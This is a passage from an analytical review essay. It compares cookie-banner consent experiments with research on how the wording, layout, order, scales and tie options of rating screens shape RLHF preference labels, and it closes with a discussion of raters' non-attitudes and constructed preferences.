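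These results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers highlighted different buttons. Most people accept on a neutral banner, so highlighting "accept" can persuade only the minority who would have done something else. Farronato and colleagues report an acceptance rate of 83% in Bielova's study without manipulative design, so highlighting "accept" could raise acceptance by at most 17 points, while highlighting "decline" could lower it by up to 83. Highlighting "decline" may also have interrupted a habit of clicking the bright button. The US experiment never tested a highlighted "decline" button, so it can't contradict the French finding.

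Sample size matters too. If Bielova's team divided participants evenly, about 660 people saw each banner. With acceptance around 80%, the margin of error on the difference between two banners would be roughly 4 points, so the study could easily miss an effect as small as the one in the US experiment. Grassl's estimates, from 228 users who each saw all eight websites, were less precise than those from the thousands of banners in the US experiment.

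"Visual emphasis" also covers many designs. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) points out that Utz's team tested one blue button and did not vary the highlight colour, the text colour or the format of the "reject" button. Farronato and colleagues made the alternatives grey. Both results provide little evidence about the effect of printing "reject" in pale grey on white.

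In *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (2020), Dominique Machuletz and Rainer Böhme showed some of their 150 university students a highlighted button that selected every data-processing purpose at once. Those students agreed to more purposes than the control group, but they were worse at remembering what they had chosen, and more of them regretted it when the researchers reminded them. Bielova's team does not compare its results with this experiment because the experiment didn't use a similar control banner. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the button's colour from that of its convenience. Most banner experiments show only that a design changes choices, but the regret in this one suggests that the design moved people away from what they wanted on reflection.

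### Wording and repetition

Researchers have much less evidence about wording. Farronato and colleagues didn't test it because they couldn't recruit enough participants to cover the many possible variations. They do mention the prompt that Apple requires before an iPhone app can track its user. About 44% of people accepted it in 2024, well below the 61% to 65% in their own study. Apple's wording discourages sharing, but its prompt also lists refusal first, and people may consider data from their phones more sensitive, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

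Bielova and colleagues complain that many banners use legal jargon and long sentences, or describe the benefits of cookies without mentioning the drawbacks. If so, a fair layout may not be enough for an informed choice. The MIT study also suggests this, since an irrelevant reassurance made students less careful about their privacy.

The European Data Protection Board fears that repeated banners may wear people down. Farronato and colleagues tested this by showing half of their participants a banner at most once every 10 minutes and the other half at most once every 60 minutes. The first group saw banners on 53% of the websites they visited and the second on 30%. The two groups' choices did not differ detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 7 points. This is limited evidence against click fatigue, because both groups had already been seeing banners for years and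 neither went a week without any.

Participants closed more banners as the week went on, by about 2 points a day. The researchers think people were probably losing interest in the study. Fatigue with banners would look much the same, and the data can't separate the two because the passage of time wasn't randomized.

The design of the banners people see repeatedly may affect their choices more than how often they see them. Bielova's team found that the design of earlier banners affected what participants chose on later, neutral ones, at least for a short time. A visitor who has spent years on websites that made refusal tedious may click "accept" out of habit even when refusing is just as easy. That click would look like a preference, though it would partly be an effect of the earlier banners.

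Farronato and colleagues chose a new layout for each website in the US experiment because a pilot had shown no sign that one banner affected choices on the next. But if French users' habits shifted within a single study, a manipulative banner may have influenced some of the US clicks on a neutral banner a few minutes later.

### Time, welfare and the "accept" default

Participants spent an average of 7.34 seconds on each neutral banner in ordinary browsing and visited about 53 websites a week. If every website had shown a banner, they would have spent six and a half minutes a week on banners. At the average US wage of $36 an hour, that time is worth about $4.

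To work out which banner served people best, Farronato and colleagues fitted a model of how they choose. It gives each option $k$ a utility $u_k$ and assumes that a person picks it with probability

$$P_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_m e^{u_m}}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula again, with more than two options. The utilities depend on how a person feels about tracking, what she thinks the X does, and how much she dislikes opening the settings menu. The model sorts people into three types. If rejecting has a utility of 0, accepting has a utility of 2.66 for "acceptors" (45% of people), −4.96 for "rejectors" (18%) and 1.21 for "discerners" (37%), who are also more willing to choose particular kinds of cookie.

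With the researchers' estimates for the first day of the study, the formula gives a rejector who believes that closing a banner refuses cookies a 69% chance of rejecting on a neutral banner and a 27% chance of closing it. If the website hides "reject", her chance of rejecting falls to 13% and her chance of closing the banner rises to 74%. On most US websites, closing the banner allows tracking, which gives her a utility of −4.96 instead of the 0 she expected.

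The welfare calculation corrects for such mistakes. For each type of person, the benefit from a design is

$$\log \sum_k e^{u_k} + \sum_k P_k d_k$$

The first term is the value she expects from having the choice. In the second, $d_k$ is the difference between what an option gives her and what she expected it to give. The settings menu takes four extra seconds, and the researchers converted utility into money by valuing that time at each participant's estimated hourly wage. For someone earning $42 an hour, the extra time over 53 websites is worth about $2.50. Only the differences between the rows below are meaningful.

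| Banner and default | Average, $ per week | Acceptors | Rejectors | Discerners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides "reject"; closing accepts | 2.03 | 2.69 | −2.63 | 3.43 |
| Neutral; closing rejects | 2.58 | 2.66 | 0.91 | 3.28 |
| Neutral; closing accepts | 2.65 | 2.92 | −0.12 | 3.63 |
| Neutral; closing accepts and everyone knows it | 2.89 | 3.10 | 0.60 | 3.73 |

Removing obstruction is worth about 60 cents a week to the average person, and much more to rejectors. Surprisingly, neutral banners serve people best on average when closing them means accepting, though the advantage over a "reject" default is only 7 cents a week. Acceptors gain 26 cents and discerners 35 cents, while rejectors lose $1.03. Choosing once in the browser is worth considerably more than any of these banner designs, mostly because it saves time.

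There are several reasons to be cautious about basing a policy on those 7 cents. The researchers report no margin of error for them. They also calculated the effect of telling everyone what the X does only for the "accept" default, so the last row can't be compared fairly with the other defaults. Both versions of the paper also contain an unexplained inconsistency. In the main results, 52% of participants thought closing meant rejecting and 22% thought it meant accepting, but the description of the model swaps the two figures. This may be a slip in the text, since the discussion of the results fits the figures in the main results. If the swap also affected the calculations, the comparison between defaults could change.

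A deeper limitation is that the model treats choices on a neutral banner, made with correct beliefs about the X, as showing what is good for people. The January version states this assumption explicitly. The "accept" default does well largely because most people accept on neutral banners. The welfare estimates assume that those clicks match people's considered judgement, so they can't be used to test whether that is true. They also leave out any effect one person's data has on the privacy of others.

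### Who installs a browser extension

People who guard their privacy closely may not install an extension that records their browsing for a week in return for $7.50. Of the 917 people who were eligible, 877 agreed to take part. But the first page of the survey mentioned the extension, so others could have left before they were asked, and some privacy-minded people would never join Prolific.

The January revision tries to answer this worry with a new survey of 320 of the original participants, 471 other Americans and 471 people in the EU. All three groups gave similar answers about privacy. On average, they rated the importance of control over their information at 4.38 out of 5, and 95.3% preferred a banner with a visible "reject" button to one without.

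This is only modest reassurance, because all the respondents came from Prolific and the survey recorded stated preferences, which were a poor guide to clicks in the main experiment. Participants who said they valued privacy highly were 7 percentage points more likely to reject all cookies but not measurably less likely to accept them all. People with the same attitudes may click differently, so matching attitudes don't show that clicks would match.

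Bielova and colleagues cite acceptance rates on neutral banners of 60% in a US study and 72% in Utz's German study, and the French rate was higher still. So the people who installed the extension do not look unusually willing to accept cookies. If the extension study did miss people who care about privacy, it probably understated the effect of obstruction on the whole population. Hiding "reject" removed roughly 70% of rejections, and the same proportional drop would lower the rejection rate by more percentage points in a group where more people wanted to reject.

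### What a fair banner leaves unexplained

Ginger Zhe Jin (2026), an economist who discussed the paper at the US Federal Trade Commission, was surprised that 61% to 65% of people accepted cookies on the neutral banner. She asked whether this was too high compared with privacy surveys, and whether people accepted because they feared losing convenience. Participants' explanations give her some support. Of those who accepted, 38.6% mentioned trust in the website, 21.9% convenience and 17.6% making the website work properly, none of which amounts to approval of tracking.

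"Accept all" also combines choices that people might prefer to make separately. On the neutral banner, only 3% of choices accepted some kinds of cookie and refused others. Across all layouts, 83% of people who chose selectively allowed cookies for preferences and functionality, but only 7% allowed advertising cookies. These people are unlikely to be typical, but a person could still dislike advertising cookies, say so in a survey, and click "accept all" because she wants the website to remember her settings.

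The clicks still carry some information. Participants accepted less often on adult, political and government websites, and 7 points more often on websites they normally visited. Differences between people were more than five times as large as differences between websites, which suggests each person had a fairly stable tendency. Random clicking would not produce that stability, though habit could account for some of it.

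Based on this evidence, designers of choice screens should first check whether any option takes extra steps and what happens if the user does nothing. They can check colours and order later, unless these work against a strong habit. Even with a well-designed screen, they should still expect clicks to differ from survey answers. About 6 in 10 people accepted cookies on the neutral banner, but none of its buttons let them say whether they liked what companies do with their data.

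## How the question and the screen change pairwise labels

A website earns money when visitors accept tracking, so its designer has a reason to push them towards accepting. A developer who collects preference labels usually has no reason to favour answer A or answer B. If the rating screen pushes raters towards one, it probably does so by accident, though such accidents are likely. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that developers' instructions, wording and answer formats differ strikingly, and that their technical reports often explain these choices only partly or not at all.

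The table matches each part of a rating screen with the cookie banner feature it most resembles, and lists the material researchers used when they varied that part.

| Part of the rating screen | Closest lever on a banner | Material in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and training | Explanation of what cookies do | Driving game, driving videos |
| Wording of the question | Wording of the request | Driving game |
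| Information about each option | List of purposes, grey text | Driving game, chatbot answers |
| Left-right order | Order of the buttons | Text in several languages |
| Rating scale | "Accept all" or a choice for each purpose | Chatbot answers, audio clips |
| "Tie", "both bad" or "skip" | The X and its default | Web pages ("tie" only) |

In cookie banners, obstruction and pre-ticked boxes had the largest effects, but neither has a close equivalent in a choice between A and B. Choosing either answer takes one click, and neither is selected in advance, so a result as lopsided as the one Utz and colleagues got from pre-ticked boxes would be surprising.

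Wording is a more obvious worry. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, cite survey research in which people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Opinion questions are more sensitive to wording than factual ones, and "which answer is better?" is at least partly a question of opinion. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is in effect a survey, and that developers disclose too little about how they run it.

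### Two ways to judge a path

The most detailed experiments on wording and information use a driving game. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught people to drive a van around a grid. Players lose one point per move, or two on brick, and 50 for hitting a sheep. They gain one point for a coin and 50 for reaching the destination. Participants then compared pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long. Because the researchers had set the points, they could calculate which path people should choose under different theories of how people judge.

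One theory, partial return, holds that people compare the points each path has collected. Another, regret, holds that they compare how many points each path throws away relative to the best possible driving. If $S$ is a path's score and $V$ is the most the van can still earn from a given square, then in a game without chance events

$$R = V_{\text{start}} - (S + V_{\text{end}})$$

is the path's regret. The two theories predict

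$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma(S_A - S_B) \quad \text{or} \quad P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma(R_B - R_A).$$

Suppose the van starts five moves from the destination. Path A goes three moves away from the destination and picks up a coin on the last square, for a score of −2. Path B goes three moves towards the destination and scores −3. Under the partial return formula, A has a 73% chance of being chosen. But A ends eight moves from the destination and B only two, so A has a regret of 5 and B has none. Under the regret formula, A's chance of being chosen is less than 1%.

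Both predictions could describe a person who wants to earn points. The difference matters because RLHF researchers usually assume partial return. If people judge by regret, they will reject the path with the coin, and an algorithm that assumes partial return may then assign coins a negative value. Other researchers have looked for a formula that fits people's judgments better, while Hatgis-Kessell's team tried to get people to judge by the formula the algorithm assumes.

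They did this in three ways:

- They showed participants hidden quantities. Some people saw each path's score and others saw its regret, under the name "opportunity cost". Nobody told them to use these numbers.
- They trained participants to calculate either the score or the best total still within reach, with practice and feedback.
- They changed the question. The standard version was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked which path "has better immediate outcomes", to encourage judging by score, or "reflects better decision-making", to encourage judging by regret.

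The percentages below are the share of choices that matched the theory the researchers were aiming for.

| Change | Target | People (changed / standard) | Standard | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the number | Score | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showed the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained people | Score | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Trained people | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
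| Trained people, then switched games | Score | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Trained people, then switched games | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changed the question | Score | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changed the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing the numbers had a large effect, although the groups did not judge the same mixture of paths. Pairs in which one path ended the game early, for instance by reaching the destination, made up 21% of the control group's choices and 46% of the choices in the group that saw scores. Those pairs may be easier to predict. But even if all of them matched the theory, the different mixture would raise the match from 48.6% to only about 65%, so showing the numbers must account for some of the increase. Developers can't copy this intervention, because the points are what they are trying to learn from the labels.

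Training worked about as well, but the trained groups also answered a different question, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so the experiment can't separate the effects of training and wording. The comprehension and attention checks removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

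Changing only the question moved choices about 10 points towards score but did not measurably move them towards regret. People were already choosing by regret about 70% of the time, which left less room for the question to help. The significance tests overstate the certainty of the 10-point shift because they treat more than 400 choices as separate observations, although nine people per group made them.

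The effect of a question's wording was hard to predict in a version of the game with random tunnels. Chance events meant that a good decision could turn out badly, and the researchers wrote one question to draw attention to decisions and another to draw attention to outcomes. The "better decision-making" question did not significantly increase judging by regret, but the outcome question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", did. The researchers had drafted candidate wordings and chosen between them by a ranked vote among themselves.

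### Training that failed to transfer

In practice, a developer would want to train raters on one task and use them on another. To test whether the training carries over, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people on the van game and then gave them a spaceship game with different point values. People trained to compare scores kept doing so, but those trained to compare regret chose no differently from the control group.

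The researchers suspect fatigue. The regret group found it harder to focus, averaging 2.4 on a seven-point difficulty scale compared with 1.2 for the score group. Its members were also less confident that they could work out the quantity they had learned. Fatigue is plausible, but regret training had raised the match by less than 7 points even in the original game, and an effect that small could easily disappear among ten people.

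Participants agreed more often with the rule that failed to transfer. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned in the original experiment, the regret group averaged 6.3 out of 7 and the score group averaged 4.2. So training got the score group to label by a rule they only half accepted.

Whether that is a distortion depends on what the developer wants from raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes between asking raters to extend the designers' judgement, to provide evidence, and to exercise authority of their own. Teaching raters the designers' rule is good instruction if they are there to extend the designers' judgement, but if they have their own authority, it overrides the views the developer set out to collect.

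The changed labels were often more useful to the algorithm, too. When the researchers used the matching formula to fit points to the labels, those from most of the changed screens led to near-perfect driving more often than the control labels did. Training in the score rule on the original game was an exception. This benefit may not carry over to chatbots, because most RLHF for language models treats an answer as a single step. With no later moves to consider, the difference between partial return and regret largely disappears. The experiments also gave evidence that the same aims can produce different choices when the question or the displayed information changes, and that evidence does carry over.

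### What raters believe about the car

Raters may also think about what the system will do with their label. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long one away from it. A perfect driver should take the short road, but if the trained car is likely to copy the manoeuvre badly, a sensible rater will choose the long one, even though the car in the video drove along the cliff without trouble.

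To find out whether people reason this way, the researchers recruited 259 people to help improve a simulated self-driving car. Some first watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely. Others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in both clips of each pair, but it drove faster in one and more cautiously in the other.

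After quality checks, the analysis covered 46 people in each group. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). In random pairs with one person from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the person who saw the safe video. Neither group differed detectably from the control group.

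The researchers used only the answers that participants gave with the highest confidence, and the videos may have affected which answers those were. Seeing a crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general. But people who had seen the crash described the car itself as less safe when the researchers asked what skills it needed to learn. So the video probably changed their beliefs about the car, though it may also have made them more cautious.

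Changing what raters believe about an agent can improve their labels. Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a grid with cliffs and varied how often it moved at random. When it never did, labels from a simulated rater who knew this led to an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 for labels from one who expected random moves half the time. When the agent did move at random half the time, the correct belief led to a return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for a rater who expected no random moves. But when it moved at random 10% of the time, the correct belief led to a lower return (1.47) than expecting no random moves (3.11).

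The researchers recommend showing raters representative footage of what the system can currently do, which corrects their beliefs. They distinguish this from manipulating raters with footage that hides the crashes. The same distinction applies to cookie banners. An accurate account of what advertising cookies do might lower acceptance a great deal without distorting people's choices. By contrast, the irrelevant reassurance in the MIT privacy experiment gave students no good reason to be less careful.

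### What the screen shows of two texts

Experiments on text are closer to ordinary chatbot training. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested a screen that breaks two chatbot answers into short claims, links similar ones and prints the less relevant ones in paler grey. Each of 160 people judged five pairs on this screen and five on a standard one. Accuracy was 61.6% on the standard screen and 66.3% on the new one, where each judgement took 18 seconds longer on average. The gain rose to 6.4 points when the researchers excluded people who said they were completely certain.

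"Accuracy" here means agreement with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preference labels. Earlier raters produced those labels on a conventional screen, so the experiment shows that the new screen made people agree with those raters more often. It used only ten pairs, and the researchers had excluded questions that needed specialist knowledge.

Paler text is also a form of visual emphasis, like the grey buttons on a cookie banner, but here an AI model selects which text to fade. Shi and colleagues say that their design suits comparisons of facts and tasks better than judgements of tone or style. A developer who used it for every comparison would probably collect labels that gave facts more weight and tone less. The developer may want that, but using the design this way would be a decision about what counts as a good answer as well as a way to reduce mistakes.

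An earlier pilot shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a screen. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) gave six trained raters a new screen that could highlight matching words in an article and its summaries. All six said the highlighting was useful, though one never used it. Agreement between raters fell from 0.59 to 0.46 on kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the raters had used the old screen for six months, and the new one also asked them to rank several summaries instead of picking the best. Agreement recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 judgements, so unfamiliarity probably caused some of the fall.

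### Left and right

Order effects on labels seem to be small, as they were on banners. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation of language models, repeated a random 10% of its comparisons with the two answers swapped. Human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. Position therefore changed at most the remaining verdicts, fewer than one in ten, and presumably not all of those, since people sometimes judge the same pair differently even when the order is the same.

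*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an Nvidia dataset in which raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. This may not be an order effect, since stronger models may have written more of the second answers. But 3.7 points of the 5.1-point gap come from tasks where raters called one answer only "slightly better", which is where an order effect should appear if there is one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later dataset in the same series, also shows little lean towards either position.

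Order can matter far more when people have no other basis for choosing. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, and none of them mentioned position as a reason.

Developers can easily reduce position bias by shuffling the answers, a remedy that website operators rarely want. A reward model's input doesn't include where each answer appeared on the screen, so if positions are random, a rater's preference for the right-hand side only adds noise. If one chatbot's answers always appear on the right, the same preference systematically favours that chatbot.

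### Scales and tick boxes

Rating scales let raters express more than a choice between A and B, much as a settings menu lets a visitor accept some cookies and refuse others. In Nvidia's dataset, raters scored each of two answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, then compared them. The difference in scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the preference. But when two answers had the same score, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, because the comparison captured differences that the five-point scale was too coarse to record.

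The format can also influence which AI system looks better. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared systems that used a reward model, trained on either ratings or rankings, to choose their answers. Each evaluation format favoured the system whose reward model was trained on that format. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate the improvement.

Even a score for a single output depends on what is presented beside it. *SAM Audio* (2025), a paper about isolating sounds in recordings, reports that evaluators gave a clip lower scores when they heard it alongside a better one. Also asking which clip they preferred increased the average difference between scores by about 0.15 points and improved agreement. Side-by-side scoring took two minutes per item, while a plain comparison took one.

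Kern and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that screen layout can affect a trained model, although their 917 participants labelled single tweets rather than pairs. People who saw boxes for "hate speech" and "offensive language" on one screen marked 51.6% of tweets as offensive, while people who answered separate questions on separate screens marked between 54.4% and 59.0%. Leaving a box unticked is easy, as it was on Utz's banners, though the effect here was much smaller. The researchers then trained a model on each group's labels. The separate-screen models agreed closely with one another about offensive language (0.86 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less closely with the single-screen model (0.68 to 0.75).

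Instructions may also affect how raters use a scale. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that one labelling company gave hedged labels more often and another gave strong labels more often. It suggests that the companies may train their raters differently, but this is only a guess because they also worked on different languages and tasks.

### Ties, bad pairs and skipped questions

Many rating screens don't offer a tie option. Wang and colleagues left it out to stop raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for small differences. Their raters could still select "neither response is valid" when both responses were so bad that picking a winner would be pointless, and they could skip tasks. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) observes that guidelines for raters typically rule out ties, and that this has probably pushed the labels towards the Bradley-Terry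 model, which does not allow for ties. Developers may therefore have shaped choices to fit a formula unintentionally, as Hatgis-Kessell's team did on purpose.

Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, tested the effect of offering a tie option. Paid online workers compared web pages for their relevance to a search query. When they could answer "equivalent", they did so in 39% of judgements. Without that option, agreement between workers was higher, with a kappa of 0.498 instead of 0.253. The majority choices were also more consistent. If the majority preferred page A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C, and this held for 96% of sets of three pages without the tie option and 75% with it.

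Forced choice looks better on both measures, but neither proves that the forced answers reflect real preferences. Each set of 12 pages contained four from each of three levels of relevance. Suppose workers always ranked the levels correctly but tossed a coin between pages on the same level. A contradiction could then arise only among three pages on one level. Of the 220 possible groups of three pages, 12 are of this kind, and coin tosses would produce a contradiction in a quarter of those on average. About 99% of the groups would therefore be consistent, even though workers had made many of their choices arbitrarily.

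Offering a tie has drawbacks too. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) simulated observers who chose "no preference" whenever a difference was below a certain threshold. The estimates became more precise, but they understated real differences because small preferences were recorded as ties. The option also doesn't stop people from choosing between two bad answers. In *PARIKSHA*, human raters still picked a winner in 53% of cases where they judged that both answers contained hallucinations (made-up content). They may have had good reason, since one false answer can be worse than another.

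The developer also has to decide how to interpret ties, just as a website has to decide how to interpret a closed banner. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. Ties made up 11.4% of votes for a typical pair of chatbots and 21.1% when the chatbots were closely matched. Suppose that of 100 voters, 45 prefer A, 34 prefer B and 21 have no preference. If the developer discards the ties, A wins 57% of the remaining votes. If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, A wins 55.5%, and the gap between the fitted Bradley-Terry scores shrinks by about a fifth.

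On a screen with no tie button, those 21 people have to pick an answer. If they pick at random, the result will be close to the half-vote version. If they all pick B because it is longer, B wins by 55 votes to 45, and the reward model learns to score B higher even though fewer people favoured it.

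## Whether raters hold a judgement that the interface could distort

If 21 of 100 voters have no preference and the screen makes them pick anyway, it is odd to say that the screen distorted their preferences. In the algebra for surveys and clicks, an error is the distance between a person's answer and her considered judgement. If she has no judgement about a question, there is no such distance for a better screen to reduce.

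Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that RLHF developers have worked hard on combining labels but have hardly asked whether the labels contain preferences at all. Most of the paper's concepts come from survey research and psychology.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers correlated only weakly on several issues. He concluded that many of them had no opinion. According to later work by Jon Krosnick, such people answer anyway because they want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. The results shift dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that well-informed people also give such non-attitudes on questions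 they have never considered.

Someone who constructs a preference does care about something relevant. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people build a ranking of their options when asked, out of whatever seems relevant at the time, rather than carrying a complete one around. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had found an example in 1971. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and another a 20% chance of $50. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. The usual explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. Two analysts, one given only the prices and the other only the choices, would infer opposite rankings for the same people.

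This changes what a developer can hope to fix. Ghafouri and colleagues write a rater's preference between two answers as

$$\theta \in \{0, 1, \varnothing\}$$

where 0 and 1 mean that she prefers one answer or the other, and $\varnothing$ means that she has no preference. The developer sees only her response under one set of conditions. A response of 1 could come from a rater who prefers that answer, from a rater who prefers the other and was misled by the screen, or from a rater with no preference who had to click something. Redesigning the screen helps the misled rater. It can't recover a preference from the rater who has none.

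A rater with no view about two explanations of a tax rule could still reach a considered judgement by reading the rule. But if people construct preferences as they go, two equally careful ways of comparing the explanations might lead her to different verdicts, and then there is no single judgement for the label to match.

### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets. In PRISM, which supplied the earlier example about South Africa's president, people scored chatbot answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart.

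| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Mean difference in scores | 23.7 | 16.3 |

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. If only 19.9% of pairs differed by 15 or more points, those pairs would have to differ by at least 58 points on average to produce an overall mean difference of 23.7. An appendix has a larger pool of 43,933 similar PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. The median and mean probably come from that pool.

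A more serious problem is that the similarity test compared prompts, although PRISM participants could score several models' answers to the same prompt. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. A rater can reasonably give different scores to different answers, so neither 19.9% nor 54.9% measures how often people contradicted themselves.

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 that are much better evidence, because in each one the same person had scored exactly the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, more than once. In the most extreme example, a chatbot answered "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and one person scored the exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers sorted the 44 cases into four categories.

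| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | An accurate answer about burying a geocache | 89, 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A chatbot repeats the prompt word for word | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A chatbot agrees with a claim about people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 |

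They classified each case by the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether reasonable criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. The Kanye answer could seem balanced one day and evasive another, so they called the ratings a constructed preference. They could think of no reason to like or dislike a standard greeting.

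The researchers classified all 18 cases about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and they take this pattern as support for their categories. The support is weak because they had already used the content to decide whether a preference was plausible. The scores don't separate the categories either. The person who gave a score of 15 to an accurate answer about geocaching may have had no opinion about it or may have misread it. Misreading is how the researchers explain the score of 47 for a chatbot that merely repeated the prompt. They acknowledge that they are interpreting behaviour and cannot observe what anyone was thinking.

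The sample is also very small. Three scores for one greeting make three pairs, so one person's "Hello" may account for three of the 25 non-attitudes. The researchers selected only pairs with conflicting scores, so the 57% is a share of inconsistencies, not of all ratings.

All of these are ratings, whereas most RLHF uses pairwise labels. The difference matters because a person can be generous one day and harsh the next. Write her score for answer $x$ on occasion $t$ as

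$$s_t(x) = q(x) + m_t + \varepsilon_t(x)$$

where $q(x)$ is her lasting view of the answer, $m_t$ is her generosity on that occasion and $\varepsilon_t(x)$ is everything else. If she compares two answers on the same occasion,

$$s_t(A) - s_t(B) = q(A) - q(B) + \varepsilon_t(A) - \varepsilon_t(B).$$

When a rater compares two greetings, her generosity affects both and cancels out. A harsh mood could lower a greeting's score from 100 to 50 without changing which of the two she picks. Neighbouring answers may also affect a score, since people in the *SAM Audio* study scored a clip lower when they heard it beside a better one. So the repeated ratings show that a single score can be a poor guide to what someone thinks, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a comparison would flip.

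### One request in two wordings

PluriHarms had no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether wording changed people's harm ratings. They found seven pairs of similar prompts, and one researcher judged that the prompts in three of those pairs made the same request in different words. Across those three pairs, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

The results varied widely around that average. Two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs produced such a gap for 5.0% of raters, compared with 22.2% for two questions about reverse-engineering an app and 24.2% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One rater scored the two reactor requests 100 and 0.

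For the app questions, the average ratings were almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3, because some people rated one wording higher and others rated the other higher. Collecting more ratings would average out most of those differences. For the reactor requests, the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7, so the wording shifted ratings in a consistent direction, and more ratings would only measure the gap more precisely. The gap may not be purely an effect of wording, though, because one request mentions a rapid increase in reactivity and ignored alarms, while the other mentions maximum power and a suppressed shutdown. A rater who knows little about reactors could reasonably find the first more alarming.

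In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful than its partner. About 8% of ratings reversed that order by more than 15 points. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. The researchers treat such reversals as non-attitudes, since a one-time misreading of the scale seems a likelier explanation than a moral view.

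### What the 18.6% measures

The paper's most quoted result will probably be that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here from the one used for similar pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of a person's ratings within a theme}}{\text{expected variance in a random group of her ratings}}.$$

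A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across the whole dataset. Most raters had ratios below 1, so their ratings had some structure. Raters below the median ratio gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than those above it, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes the combined ratings more permissive.

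The ratio does not show that, because prompts on one theme can differ in severity. Ghafouri and colleagues expect raters to score the graphic cat story higher than the milder one, which increases a rater's variance within the theme. Someone who gives every prompt about animal cruelty 95 will have a lower ratio and a higher average than someone who reserves high scores for the worst prompts. This difference alone could produce the correlation, and both raters may have firm views.

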